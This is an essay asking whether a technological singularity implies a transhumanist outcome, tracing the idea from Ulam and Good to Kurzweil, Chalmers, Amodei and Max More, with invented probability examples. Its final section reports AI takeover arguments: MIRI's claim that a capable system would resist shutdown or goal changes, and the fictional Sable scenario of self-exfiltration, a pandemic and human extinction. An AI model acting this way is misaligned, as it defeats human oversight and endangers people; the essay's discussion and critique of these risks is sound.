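# Does a singularity imply transhumanism? The argument, the other possible outcomes and the charge of wishful thinking

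## What do "singularity" and "transhumanism" mean?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change so fast and so deep that human affairs cannot go on as before. Most writers on the subject expect intelligence greater than human, probably artificial, to set it off. Transhumanism is the view that people can use technology to overcome basic human limits, especially ageing, and that it would be good if they did. The first is a possible event and the second is an outlook, but many people combine them, expecting a singularity to end ageing, improve minds and perhaps let people live inside a computer. Critics call that combination wishful thinking. Whether a singularity would do those things is a separate question from whether people believe it would mostly because they want it to. Both questions are hard to discuss because the two terms are usually used loosely.

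### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest use of the word "singularity" that later writers cite comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of computing, written by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam the year after he died (Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*). Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people know it could not continue. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, for instance because it grows without limit.) Ulam describes the idea in only one sentence, which is his paraphrase of the conversation, and he doesn't mention thinking machines there.

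The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He used "ultraintelligent" for a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. The usual word now is "superintelligence". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

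Good's proviso is sometimes left out. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted the passage forty years later but stopped just before it. Bostrom has written about the dangers elsewhere, so he was hardly hiding them, but the omission greatly changes the meaning of Good's sentence. Good warned that "the sign is uncertain" on the machine's value before suggesting a figure of one "megakeynes". That is a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which another author had estimated at £100 billion or more. Good thought the machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or might make it redundant. The benefit he had in mind was the survival of the species, not longer lives for individuals.

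Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, faster progress would bring only a glut of riches that people never properly absorbed. He based his argument about speed on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can test designs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speed would outpace humans much as humans outpaced other animals.

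Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks and their users might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. In the last two cases the superhuman minds start out as human ones, which is close to what transhumanists hope for, whereas superhuman computers might need no human involvement after the start. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named human extinction as one possible result, and immortality as part of the best one.

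The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which presents many exponential curves and describes people merging with their machines. According to the online forum LessWrong, he dates the singularity to 2045.

### Three schools

People had come to use "singularity" for so many different things that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a stronger one.

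*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school of thought. Its core claim is that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, while people intuitively expect change to continue at its recent rate. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular technologies, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

*The event horizon* is Vinge's version of the singularity. He argues that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, so the future will be different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong version of this claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play chess as well as it does. In a debate on the Extropians email list, Hal Finney (1998) described the appeal of a similar analogy, that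 a human trying to understand a posthuman is like an insect trying to understand a human.

The chess example does not fully support the strong claim, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict, fairly safely, that it will win. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the more general point that unpredictability does not follow from speed, so anyone who believes in both needs a separate argument for each.

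*The intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to half of another improvement of the same size, one improvement yields 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two, and the process fizzles out. With an average of 0.9, the total is ten. Once the average passes one, the sum grows without bound, and growth continues until it reaches physical limits.

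There is a toy version about speed in the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early primer for enthusiasts. A machine mind designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves into it, and designs the next one in half the time. If the first redesign takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. That would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. (The writers add straight away that the real thing is not quite so simple, and real chips have physical limits.)

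Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases by what AI systems must improve to produce an explosion. Improving AI software may be enough, or they may also have to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. How fast an explosion could go depends a good deal on which case holds, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

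Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people mix up the schools. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the rule that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years) to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, is predicting something that would be unpredictable under the strong event horizon claim. They also assume that progress will continue at its human pace, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. Yudkowsky also objected to an older extropian definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because it contained no argument and had no consequences.

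From here on, "singularity" has the broad meaning it had at the start: change so fast and deep that human affairs cannot go on as before, usually caused by greater-than-human intelligence. "Intelligence explosion" means the feedback loop that might produce it. Of the three schools, this use of "singularity" is closest to the core claim of Yudkowsky's own. It doesn't assume that change follows smooth curves or that what comes after a singularity is completely unknowable. If it were unknowable, nobody could forecast immortality or extinction.

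### What transhumanists believe

Transhumanist hopes are much older than the idea of a singularity, and the early ones did not depend on runaway artificial intelligence. In the 1790s the Marquis de Condorcet wondered whether the human lifespan might keep growing without a fixed limit. Bostrom recounts that Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira with a few friends and woken a century later to see how America was doing. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" for "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

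The modern sense comes from the philosopher Max More, who came up with the word independently in 1990. More repeats his early definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, which says that transhumanism covers philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values." This differs from Huxley's view because it does not require man to remain man.

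*The Transhumanist FAQ* has the most quoted definition. Bostrom wrote most of it, More and others contributed, and more than fifty people commented on drafts of its first version, so it is about as close to an official text as the movement has. It defines transhumanism as a movement whose members hold that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through reason, and above all through technologies that would end ageing and greatly increase human abilities. The movement wants these technologies to be widely available. A companion definition describes transhumanism as also a field of study, which includes the dangers of such technologies.

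Transhumanism holds that human enhancement is possible and desirable. It does not include a forecast that enhancement will happen, although people often hear one. The claim that enhancement is possible is about physics, biology and engineering, while the claim that it is desirable is a value judgement. People can combine these two claims and the forecast in almost any way. An opponent of enhancement may think it is possible and coming, and dread it. A transhumanist may think it is possible and wonderful, but expect a war to prevent it. The charge of wishful thinking applies mainly to the forecast, and sometimes to the claim of possibility if someone has dismissed a technical obstacle. It doesn't apply to the value judgement, because wanting something is not a mistake about the facts.

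More draws much the same line. He holds that progress is possible and desirable but not inevitable, and that transhumanism requires no specific prediction, only "very general expectations about continued technological advance". He is not entirely consistent, though, because elsewhere in the same essay he writes that nobody can think radical transformation both possible and desirable while also thinking humanity is doomed to failure or disaster. That is right if "possible" means that humanity has a real chance of getting there. It is wrong, in a way that is easy to miss, if the word means only that nature permits the transformation. A patient can believe that a cure is possible, want it badly, and still expect to die before anyone finds it.

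The FAQ contains a forecast as well as a definition. Bostrom writes there that people will almost certainly be able to become posthuman one day, provided that civilisation continues to prosper. Like Good's claim, this forecast depends heavily on its proviso.

A posthuman is a being whose capacities go so far beyond present human ones that "human" no longer describes it well. Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Someone would scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, then run a model of that network as software. Transhumanists disagree about whether the result would be the same person. Cryonics is the storage of a legally dead person in liquid nitrogen, at −196 °C, in the hope that future technology can repair both the damage from freezing and whatever the person died of. People already pay companies for this, although nobody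 can currently revive a person stored this way.

The FAQ says posthumans could be enhanced humans, uploads or wholly synthetic artificial intelligences. A future populated only by machines that had never been human would therefore count as posthuman, even though it would do nothing for people who had hoped to live longer. In this report, a *transhumanist outcome* is a future in which living people or their descendants gain greatly extended lives and abilities through technology. This definition still includes outcomes that come too late for anyone alive today and benefit only their descendants.

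### How the two ideas met

The two ideas came together largely among the extropians. Max More and Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988. They used "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, to mean a measure of a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to improve. An email list followed in 1991, then an institute and a series of conferences. The group's stated principles included perpetual progress and "practical optimism", so hopefulness was part of the programme from early on.

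The singularity had an obvious appeal for such people. Reviving a frozen body or copying a mind needs technology far beyond anything that exists, and at the ordinary pace of research it might take centuries. A singularity would shorten the wait. The FAQ argues similarly that once superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing atom by atom) both exist, a very wide range of applications "will follow swiftly". Whether they would, and who would benefit, are separate questions.

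The Extropy Institute's *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* includes uploading, nanotechnology and cryonics in the same list of questions as "What is the Singularity?" and "When will the Singularity occur?" In *FAQ*, a July 1998 message to his fellow contributors, Bostrom (1998) similarly added the singularity and uploading to the questions that the Transhumanist FAQ, then still in draft, should answer. That September, members of the Extropians email list argued about Vinge's singularity for two weeks.

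The 2003 version of the FAQ uses the name "singularitarians" for transhumanists who focus on technologies that could produce smarter-than-human intelligence. They thought creating such an intelligence would matter more than any past technological breakthrough, and they stressed that it must have ethical sense. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky for this view. The FAQ also lists other currents of transhumanism, including some that cared more about equal access to enhancement or about abolishing suffering.

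Transhumanists disagreed about whether a singularity was coming. Bostrom reports in the FAQ that they "differ widely" in how probable they think Vinge's scenario is, although nearly all who expect a singularity expect it this century. He also writes that the vast majority of transhumanists expect superintelligence within a hundred years, so they disagree less about whether very intelligent machines will arrive than about whether everything will change abruptly when they do. He cites no survey for either statement, and both are the impressions of a well-placed insider. Two years later Bostrom wrote that some transhumanists thought it more likely that progress in AI would never bring any very sudden change. He also argued that transhumanism could do without the more radical technologies. Gene therapy, better drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine might together transform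 the human condition without a singularity.

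## Does a singularity imply a transhumanist outcome?

Strictly speaking, it does not. One event implies another only if the first could not happen without the second, and it is easy to imagine a singularity after which nobody lives a day longer. Many people who look forward to a singularity believe something weaker, which is that it would make a transhumanist outcome likely. They seldom write out their reasoning in full, but it needs five steps:

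1. The singularity produces superintelligence.
2. The superintelligence works out how to stop ageing, enhance people or upload them.
3. People survive to use these technologies.
4. Whoever holds power permits the technologies and shares them.
5. People choose to use them.

### The case for each step

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave three premises for expecting superintelligence. Machines will become as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards, some will become more intelligent than any human, and soon after that, some will be as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first stage and decades for each later one. Each premise applies only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban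 or lack of interest. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, so a singularity in his sense leads to superintelligence unless something interrupts it.

That argument only covers events up to the arrival of superintelligence. Chalmers names a cure for all known diseases as a possible benefit and the end of the human race as a possible danger, but his premises don't show which is more likely.

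Chalmers offers a reason to think that a machine good at designing machines might also be good at medicine. Let G be a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and let H be one that people care about for other reasons, such as medical research. G "loosely tracks" H if for every level y of H there is some level x of G such that any system with G above x has H above y. In that case, if G grows without limit, H must eventually pass any given level. Physics sets limits, so in practice G only has to get high enough to produce the level of H that people want. Chalmers suggests that scientific ability is more likely than happiness to grow in this way. He adds that even if a machine is a brilliant programmer but a poor biologist, it may be able to build another machine that is a good biologist.

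Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biology researcher, gave a much more concrete account of the medical step in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much their intelligence would speed up research. Biology limits the gain, because experiments take days or weeks on cells, months on animals and years on people, and greater intelligence can't make bacteria grow on command. But Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks more and better researchers would make such discoveries more often. A small number of people make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR,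 part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Amodei guesses that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in a single year, because some discoveries have to wait for others and experiments have to be repeated. He hopes that today's children may, with luck, be able to live as long as they want. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't arrive within the same 5 to 10 years.

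One of Amodei's supporting arguments is weak. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes him as saying that a life expectancy of 150 would be "on trend", since it rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. Much of that rise came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood. Doctors can't repeat that gain, and stopping old people from ageing is a different problem. Ageing is also hard to study, as Amodei himself says, because it takes decades.

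He also rejects the term "the Singularity", which he takes to mean a world transformed within seconds or days. He objects that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". But a century of medical progress in a decade would still be a singularity in the broad sense.

Kurzweil has an unusual reason for expecting people to be around to benefit, which is that they become the superintelligence themselves. Another work with Amodei's title, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes Kurzweil's prediction that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, and says he regards the singularity as inevitable. If the singularity is this merger, it does imply a transhumanist outcome, but only because Kurzweil has included one in the definition. Someone still has to show that the merger will happen, rather than machines becoming superintelligent while people stay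 as they are.

Michael Anissimov, a co-founder of the Singularity Summit conferences, argued that survival is the step that matters. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Michael Anissimov* page quotes his advice that people who hope for immortality should fund projects that reduce the risk of human extinction, not research on life extension. He thought that once that risk is low, life extension will follow "by default", because powerful economic and social forces favour it. Few such forces favour managing the risk, since everyone expects someone else to do it.

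As for whether the benefits would be shared, Bostrom points out in the Transhumanist FAQ that new technologies usually get cheaper. Experimental medical procedures reach only research subjects and the very rich at first, then become routine. Even in the poorest countries, millions of people have benefited from vaccines and penicillin. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wants companies and governments to speed this up. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he suggests first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act on what people collectively want in the long run. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

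Altman's essay is the mildest of these forecasts. He thinks the takeoff has already started, but that it will feel manageable to people living through it, with each wonder quickly becoming routine. He writes that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", people "can theoretically have anything else", though much of the argument depends on the condition in brackets. He doesn't mention ageing. He expects many people to go on living much as they do now, and at least some to "plug in" through high-bandwidth brain-computer links.

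### Worlds in which a step fails

Each of the five steps has at least one coherent counterexample, so none of them follows by logic alone.

A singularity might happen without superintelligence. Chalmers notes that an explosion in the speed of thought and an explosion in intelligence are logically independent. Suppose that engineers build minds no cleverer than ours that run a million times faster. Human affairs could hardly go on as before. But Vinge asked whether a thousand years of thinking by a dog would add up to any human insight, and ageing might be a problem of that kind for us. (It might also just need a great deal of ordinary research, in which case speed would do.)

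Superintelligence might arrive but never produce transhumanist technologies. Ageing might involve hundreds of separate kinds of damage, each needing trials that last for decades. Or the superintelligence might be able to solve the problem but never work on it. Chalmers says that, in general, someone who can do a thing will do it only if they are motivated enough and the circumstances are reasonably favourable.

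Uploading could also fail without anyone noticing. If consciousness depends on biology, as some philosophers think, an upload might behave exactly like the original person while experiencing nothing. Chalmers argues against this by imagining a brain whose neurons are replaced one at a time by perfect electronic substitutes, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Either consciousness vanishes abruptly when one tiny part is swapped, or it fades while the person sincerely insists that everything is normal, or it stays. He finds the first two very hard to believe. I would not call this a proof, and even a conscious upload might be a new person with the old one's memories.

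People might not survive to use the cures and other technologies a singularity could produce. Chalmers gives the example of a superintelligence that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence. He thinks humans could not expect to last in such a world. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 symposium, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake. Chalmers is less sure, because even a machine with good values might have to build a more powerful successor in a crisis, with no time to get the successor's values right.

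Altman's critics think he passes over this step too lightly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, replied that "the default is for everything to be not fine". This doesn't contradict Anissimov, whose "default" applies only once the danger has passed. Amodei takes the danger seriously too. His 2024 essay describes what could happen "if everything goes right", and he followed it in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes the later essay as a warning about imminent risks. In a passage from Amodei's new essay that Glenn Lockwood quotes, he says AI may be only a year or two from building its next generation without human help.

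People might survive a singularity without sharing in its benefits. Bostrom's FAQ describes a superintelligence that serves only its programmers or the company that ordered it, so that only a tiny fraction of humanity benefits. Vinge feared that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Amodei expects AI to improve health almost as a matter of course, but sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace. He is also less confident about closing the gap in GDP per person between sub-Saharan Africa (about $2,000) and the United States (about $75,000). Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes AI-enabled autocracies and new weapons of mass destruction among the problems that would remain even if AI systems were aligned.

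The benefits of a singularity could go unshared even if nobody set out to withhold them. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds that turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. At first the minds can slow down to talk to the humans outside. Soon the gap in speed is too great, and the outsiders see only a strange physical process, rather like a black hole watched from a safe distance. That singularity would not benefit anyone who had not already joined it.

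Finally, people might refuse enhancement. The novelist Damien Broderick told the 1998 symposium that he was amazed by how many people denounced the idea of living indefinitely and asked what would be sweet about life without loss. Amodei worries about an "opt out" problem, in which people turn down treatments that work, though he expects it to fade. Of the possible failures, refusal probably weakens the argument least. Transhumanists want people to have the choice, and the FAQ defends the right to remain unenhanced, so if half of humanity declined, the outcome would still be transhumanist for the other half.

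### An example with numbers

None of these worlds tells us how likely failure is. The following figures are invented, and serve only to illustrate how the steps combine. Suppose that superintelligence has arrived, and that someone gives a probability of 0.8 to people surviving, 0.9 to the technologies appearing if people survive, 0.7 to their being available to most people if they appear, and 0.8 to enough people choosing them if they are available. The chance of the whole sequence is

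0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40.

Each step is likely, but the final result is less likely than not. If four steps were equally likely, each would need a probability above 0.84 for the product to exceed one half. Multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. The 0.8 for survival is not pessimistic either, since Bostrom's FAQ called it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster before posthumanity below 20%.

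A transhumanist can reply that only one technology has to work. Suppose, again for illustration, that medicine against ageing has a 0.6 chance of working, direct enhancement of the brain 0.5 and uploading 0.4. With medicine alone, the total falls to 0.27. With all three, if their chances of failure are independent, the probability that none works is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability that at least one works is 0.88, and the total rises back to 0.39.

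Having several technologies raises the probability of a transhumanist outcome only where they can fail separately. All three require people to survive, so adding more technologies cannot lift the total above 0.8. If governments permit or ban all three together, and people accept or refuse them together, the total is only 0.45 even if the technologies are certain to work. But a government that bans uploading might allow a pill, and someone horrified by uploading might take the pill. If permission and choice are independent for each technology, the total rises to 0.50. A regime strong enough to ban one technology could probably ban the others, so the realistic figure on these inputs lies somewhere between 0.39 and 0.50.

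Anissimov's view gives a higher probability. If people survive because the superintelligence cares about them, it will probably also want to cure them, so survival makes all the later steps more likely. Giving each of those steps a probability of 0.95 makes the overall probability 0.69. The weak point is that people might also survive because the superintelligence obeys a small group that doesn't want to kill them or share with them.

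| Assumptions (all invented) | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The original four steps | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Only anti-ageing medicine could work | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Three technologies, allowed and chosen together | 0.8 × 0.88 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Three technologies, allowed and chosen separately | 0.8 × 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Survival nearly settles the rest | 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.69 |

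A transhumanist outcome includes greater abilities as well as longer lives, but Bostrom thinks anti-ageing medicine is enough on its own. He argues in the FAQ that an indefinitely long, healthy and active life would make anyone posthuman, provided they kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence. Vinge also linked long life to mental growth, writing that a mind that never grew would after a few thousand years look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

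Multiplying probabilities like this is easy to abuse. Ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.35, so a critic can make almost any forecast, including one of extinction, look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Inflating the result is just as easy. Adding 0.05 to each of the four original numbers, which few readers would notice, raises the product from 0.40 to 0.51.

### If nothing after a singularity can be predicted

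A more radical objection is that all these numbers are meaningless. Vinge wrote of an "opaque wall across the future", and if nobody can see past it, nobody can assign a probability to what lies behind it.

If the objection holds, it defeats hopeful and gloomy forecasts alike. It also leaves no basis for assigning odds, even equal ones. Chalmers lists four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligence: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. Someone who knows nothing about which is likelier might give each a quarter, but if they had started with two possibilities, integration and everything else, they might have given integration a half. Their ignorance gives them no reason to prefer either figure. An enthusiast who answers every doubt with "nobody can know" therefore has to give up the promise of immortality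 too.

In the 1998 symposium, Bostrom called unpredictability "a very strong claim", because it means that people cannot know what would follow a singularity, not merely that they do not know yet. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, since no present action would have foreseeable effects after it. Anders Sandberg, another transhumanist, complained that the claim ends discussion the way "It is the Will of God" does.

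Since abruptness alone does not make the future unpredictable, the objection needs a separate argument. Vinge argued by analogy that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The economist Robin Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can think abstractly and already have sciences that deal with minds in general. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it usually does, and noted that Vinge admitted to enjoying thinking about what would come after the singularity.

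The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in the same collection that predicting something only means giving some possible futures a higher probability than others, which is a lower standard than the objection sets. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in 1996, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Physics also lets us rule some futures out. Faster-than-light signals would allow messages to the past, which physicists have good reasons to think impossible, so even a superintelligence probably can't send such signals.

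Bostrom thought that a superintelligence's goals were the best guide to the future it would create. It would have great power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could predict roughly where the world was heading, even without knowing how it would get there. But a person might know that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure and still have no idea what the resulting universe would look like. This view seems reasonable. Forecasts about whether people will survive and benefit can be better than guesses, but they depend on what the superintelligence wants and who decides that, and a detailed description of posthuman life in 2060 deserves very little trust.

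### Transhumanism without a singularity

A singularity is not necessary for a transhumanist outcome either. Max More, who gave transhumanism its modern sense, has argued this for decades. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", he wrote in the 1998 symposium.

More expected machines to reach human-level intelligence, but he doubted that they would then leap to superintelligence. Human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to create anything smarter. A fast machine might do no better than a community of people who divided the work. He also doubted that a superintelligence would transform the world overnight, because it would need money, experiments, factories and the cooperation of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. More did grant that millions of very fast minds working together would bring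 "impressively swift improvements", so his disagreement with Vinge is partly about how swift a change must be to count as a singularity.

According to 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), More later defined a surge more carefully, as a period in which a technology grows rapidly and roughly exponentially before the growth eventually tails off. There may be several surges. He objected that a singularity seems to require many technologies to take off together at the same pace. He preferred to plan with ten scenarios, which combine five degrees of change, from technological regression to a full singularity, with two ways the change might come about, through central direction or through many people's voluntary choices.

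This matters for the five-step argument because a surge in computing need not bring a surge in medicine. Medicine could also surge on its own, and people would then live longer without superintelligence.

More returned to the subject in 2025 with two essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*: "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". In the comments under the second, a reader objected that change was not accelerating, since American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. Someone conceded in reply that economic growth showed no sign of speeding up so far, but added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, more like water turning to steam than like a smooth curve. Past growth rates are poor evidence against such a forecast, but they don't support it either.

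Amodei's forecast supports More on the main point. Amodei predicts that AI will compress the progress human biologists would otherwise have made over 50 to 100 years. If he is right about what that progress includes, people would achieve the same results without AI, only later. He guesses, for example, that unaided researchers would be on track to cure or prevent most mental illness within a century.

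So a singularity could even make a transhumanist outcome less likely. Suppose ordinary medicine has a 0.60 chance of producing one within two centuries, and a singularity would replace this with the 0.40 chance from the earlier example. The singularity would lower humanity's chances but greatly raise those of a sixty-year-old, who can't wait two centuries. Two transhumanists who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether to hope for a singularity, depending on whether they care more about themselves or their descendants.

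### Expecting it and wanting it

People's forecasts about a singularity also don't always match their values. More calls death "the greatest evil" but doubts there will be a singularity. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, writes hopefully about people becoming superhuman, but according to *Technological Singularity*, the guide to his articles on the subject, he does not treat a singularity as automatic salvation.

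A person could even expect a singularity to end badly for humans and approve of it. Chalmers thinks that machines replacing humanity would plausibly be bad from our own point of view, but he sees a case that it would be good from a neutral one, if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad overall. Vinge wrote that, despite his technological optimism, he would be more comfortable if he were a thousand years from these events instead of twenty.

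Some people mix forecasts with wishes. The novelist David Brin told the 1998 symposium that he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. That may be a good reason to want a singularity, or to work for one, but it doesn't affect the odds unless people act on it.

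## What else could follow a singularity?

Most of the futures that people imagine after a singularity differ in whether humans survive, whether technology changes them, and whether they stay in control. These three questions give eight combinations, but the last two don't apply if nobody survives, which leaves five outcomes. A transhumanist outcome requires that people survive and that technology greatly extends their lives and abilities. Only two of the five fit, and in one of them humans have lost control.

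Chalmers lists four options for humans in a world with superintelligence, which largely overlap with those above: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, people go on living but have little or no contact with the superintelligent systems, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world of its own. In inferiority, people and machines share a world, and people are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the upload. Chalmers thinks anyone who wanted to match the machines in the long run would probably have to give up their biological brain entirely.

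He prefers integration. Isolation seems to him a kind of cultural isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority may not be workable, because the machines would run much faster than people. He also thinks it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives.

Of the four options, only integration is clearly transhumanist. Isolation and inferiority could still include very long lives, since a superintelligence might cure ageing for people it otherwise ignored. But neither option makes that likely, and most versions of both involve no enhancement.

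Chalmers's list also leaves out how people would relate to each other, since it sorts futures by how people relate to machines. If a thousand people became superintelligent and eight billion did not, the thousand would be integrated and the rest would be inferior to them.

### A superintelligence with other goals

The best-known argument for extinction applies even if the machine does not hate people. It starts from two claims that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means serve nearly every end. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps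 that goal and has more energy and materials.

If the first thesis is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent mind to see that killing everyone is wrong. Not every philosopher accepts the thesis. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion might also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers himself leans towards Hume's view that reason doesn't determine a person's basic aims, though he doesn't claim to be certain.

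Neither thesis shows that real machines would have dangerous goals. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to show this with claims about how companies build AI. It argues that a system that can finish long and difficult projects must keep working towards a result when things go wrong. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it defends its pieces, changes its plans and never goes easy on an opponent. A much more capable system with the same persistence would treat human interference as another obstacle, including attempts to switch it off or change its goal.

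Persistence would be welcome if developers could choose the goal, but MIRI thinks they can't. Engineers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the examples it meets, but many different goals could produce that behavior. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI compares inner alignment to evolution. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors only to leave descendants, but it produced animals that crave sugar and fat. The craving helped them leave descendants, but it stopped serving that purpose once people learned to make junk food.

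*The Problem* also argues, more briefly, that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans. This argument is weak on its own, because developers push hard towards a small set of helpful goals rather than choosing at random. The case therefore rests mostly on the analogy with evolution, which has to show that training for one goal can reliably produce another.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare (Kraus, 2025), describes the book's central story. A fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It gets access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy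 themselves, and covers the Earth in power plants and solar panels. People die because they are in the way and because the AI uses the resources they live on for other things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans fighting a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 fighting a modern army.

Kraus doubts several of these steps. Intelligence is not the same as power, and Sable succeeds partly because the fictional company and laboratories are careless. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other highly capable AI agents with reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents aligned with humans, so the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude people. That reply depends on alignment being very hard, which Kraus was questioning.

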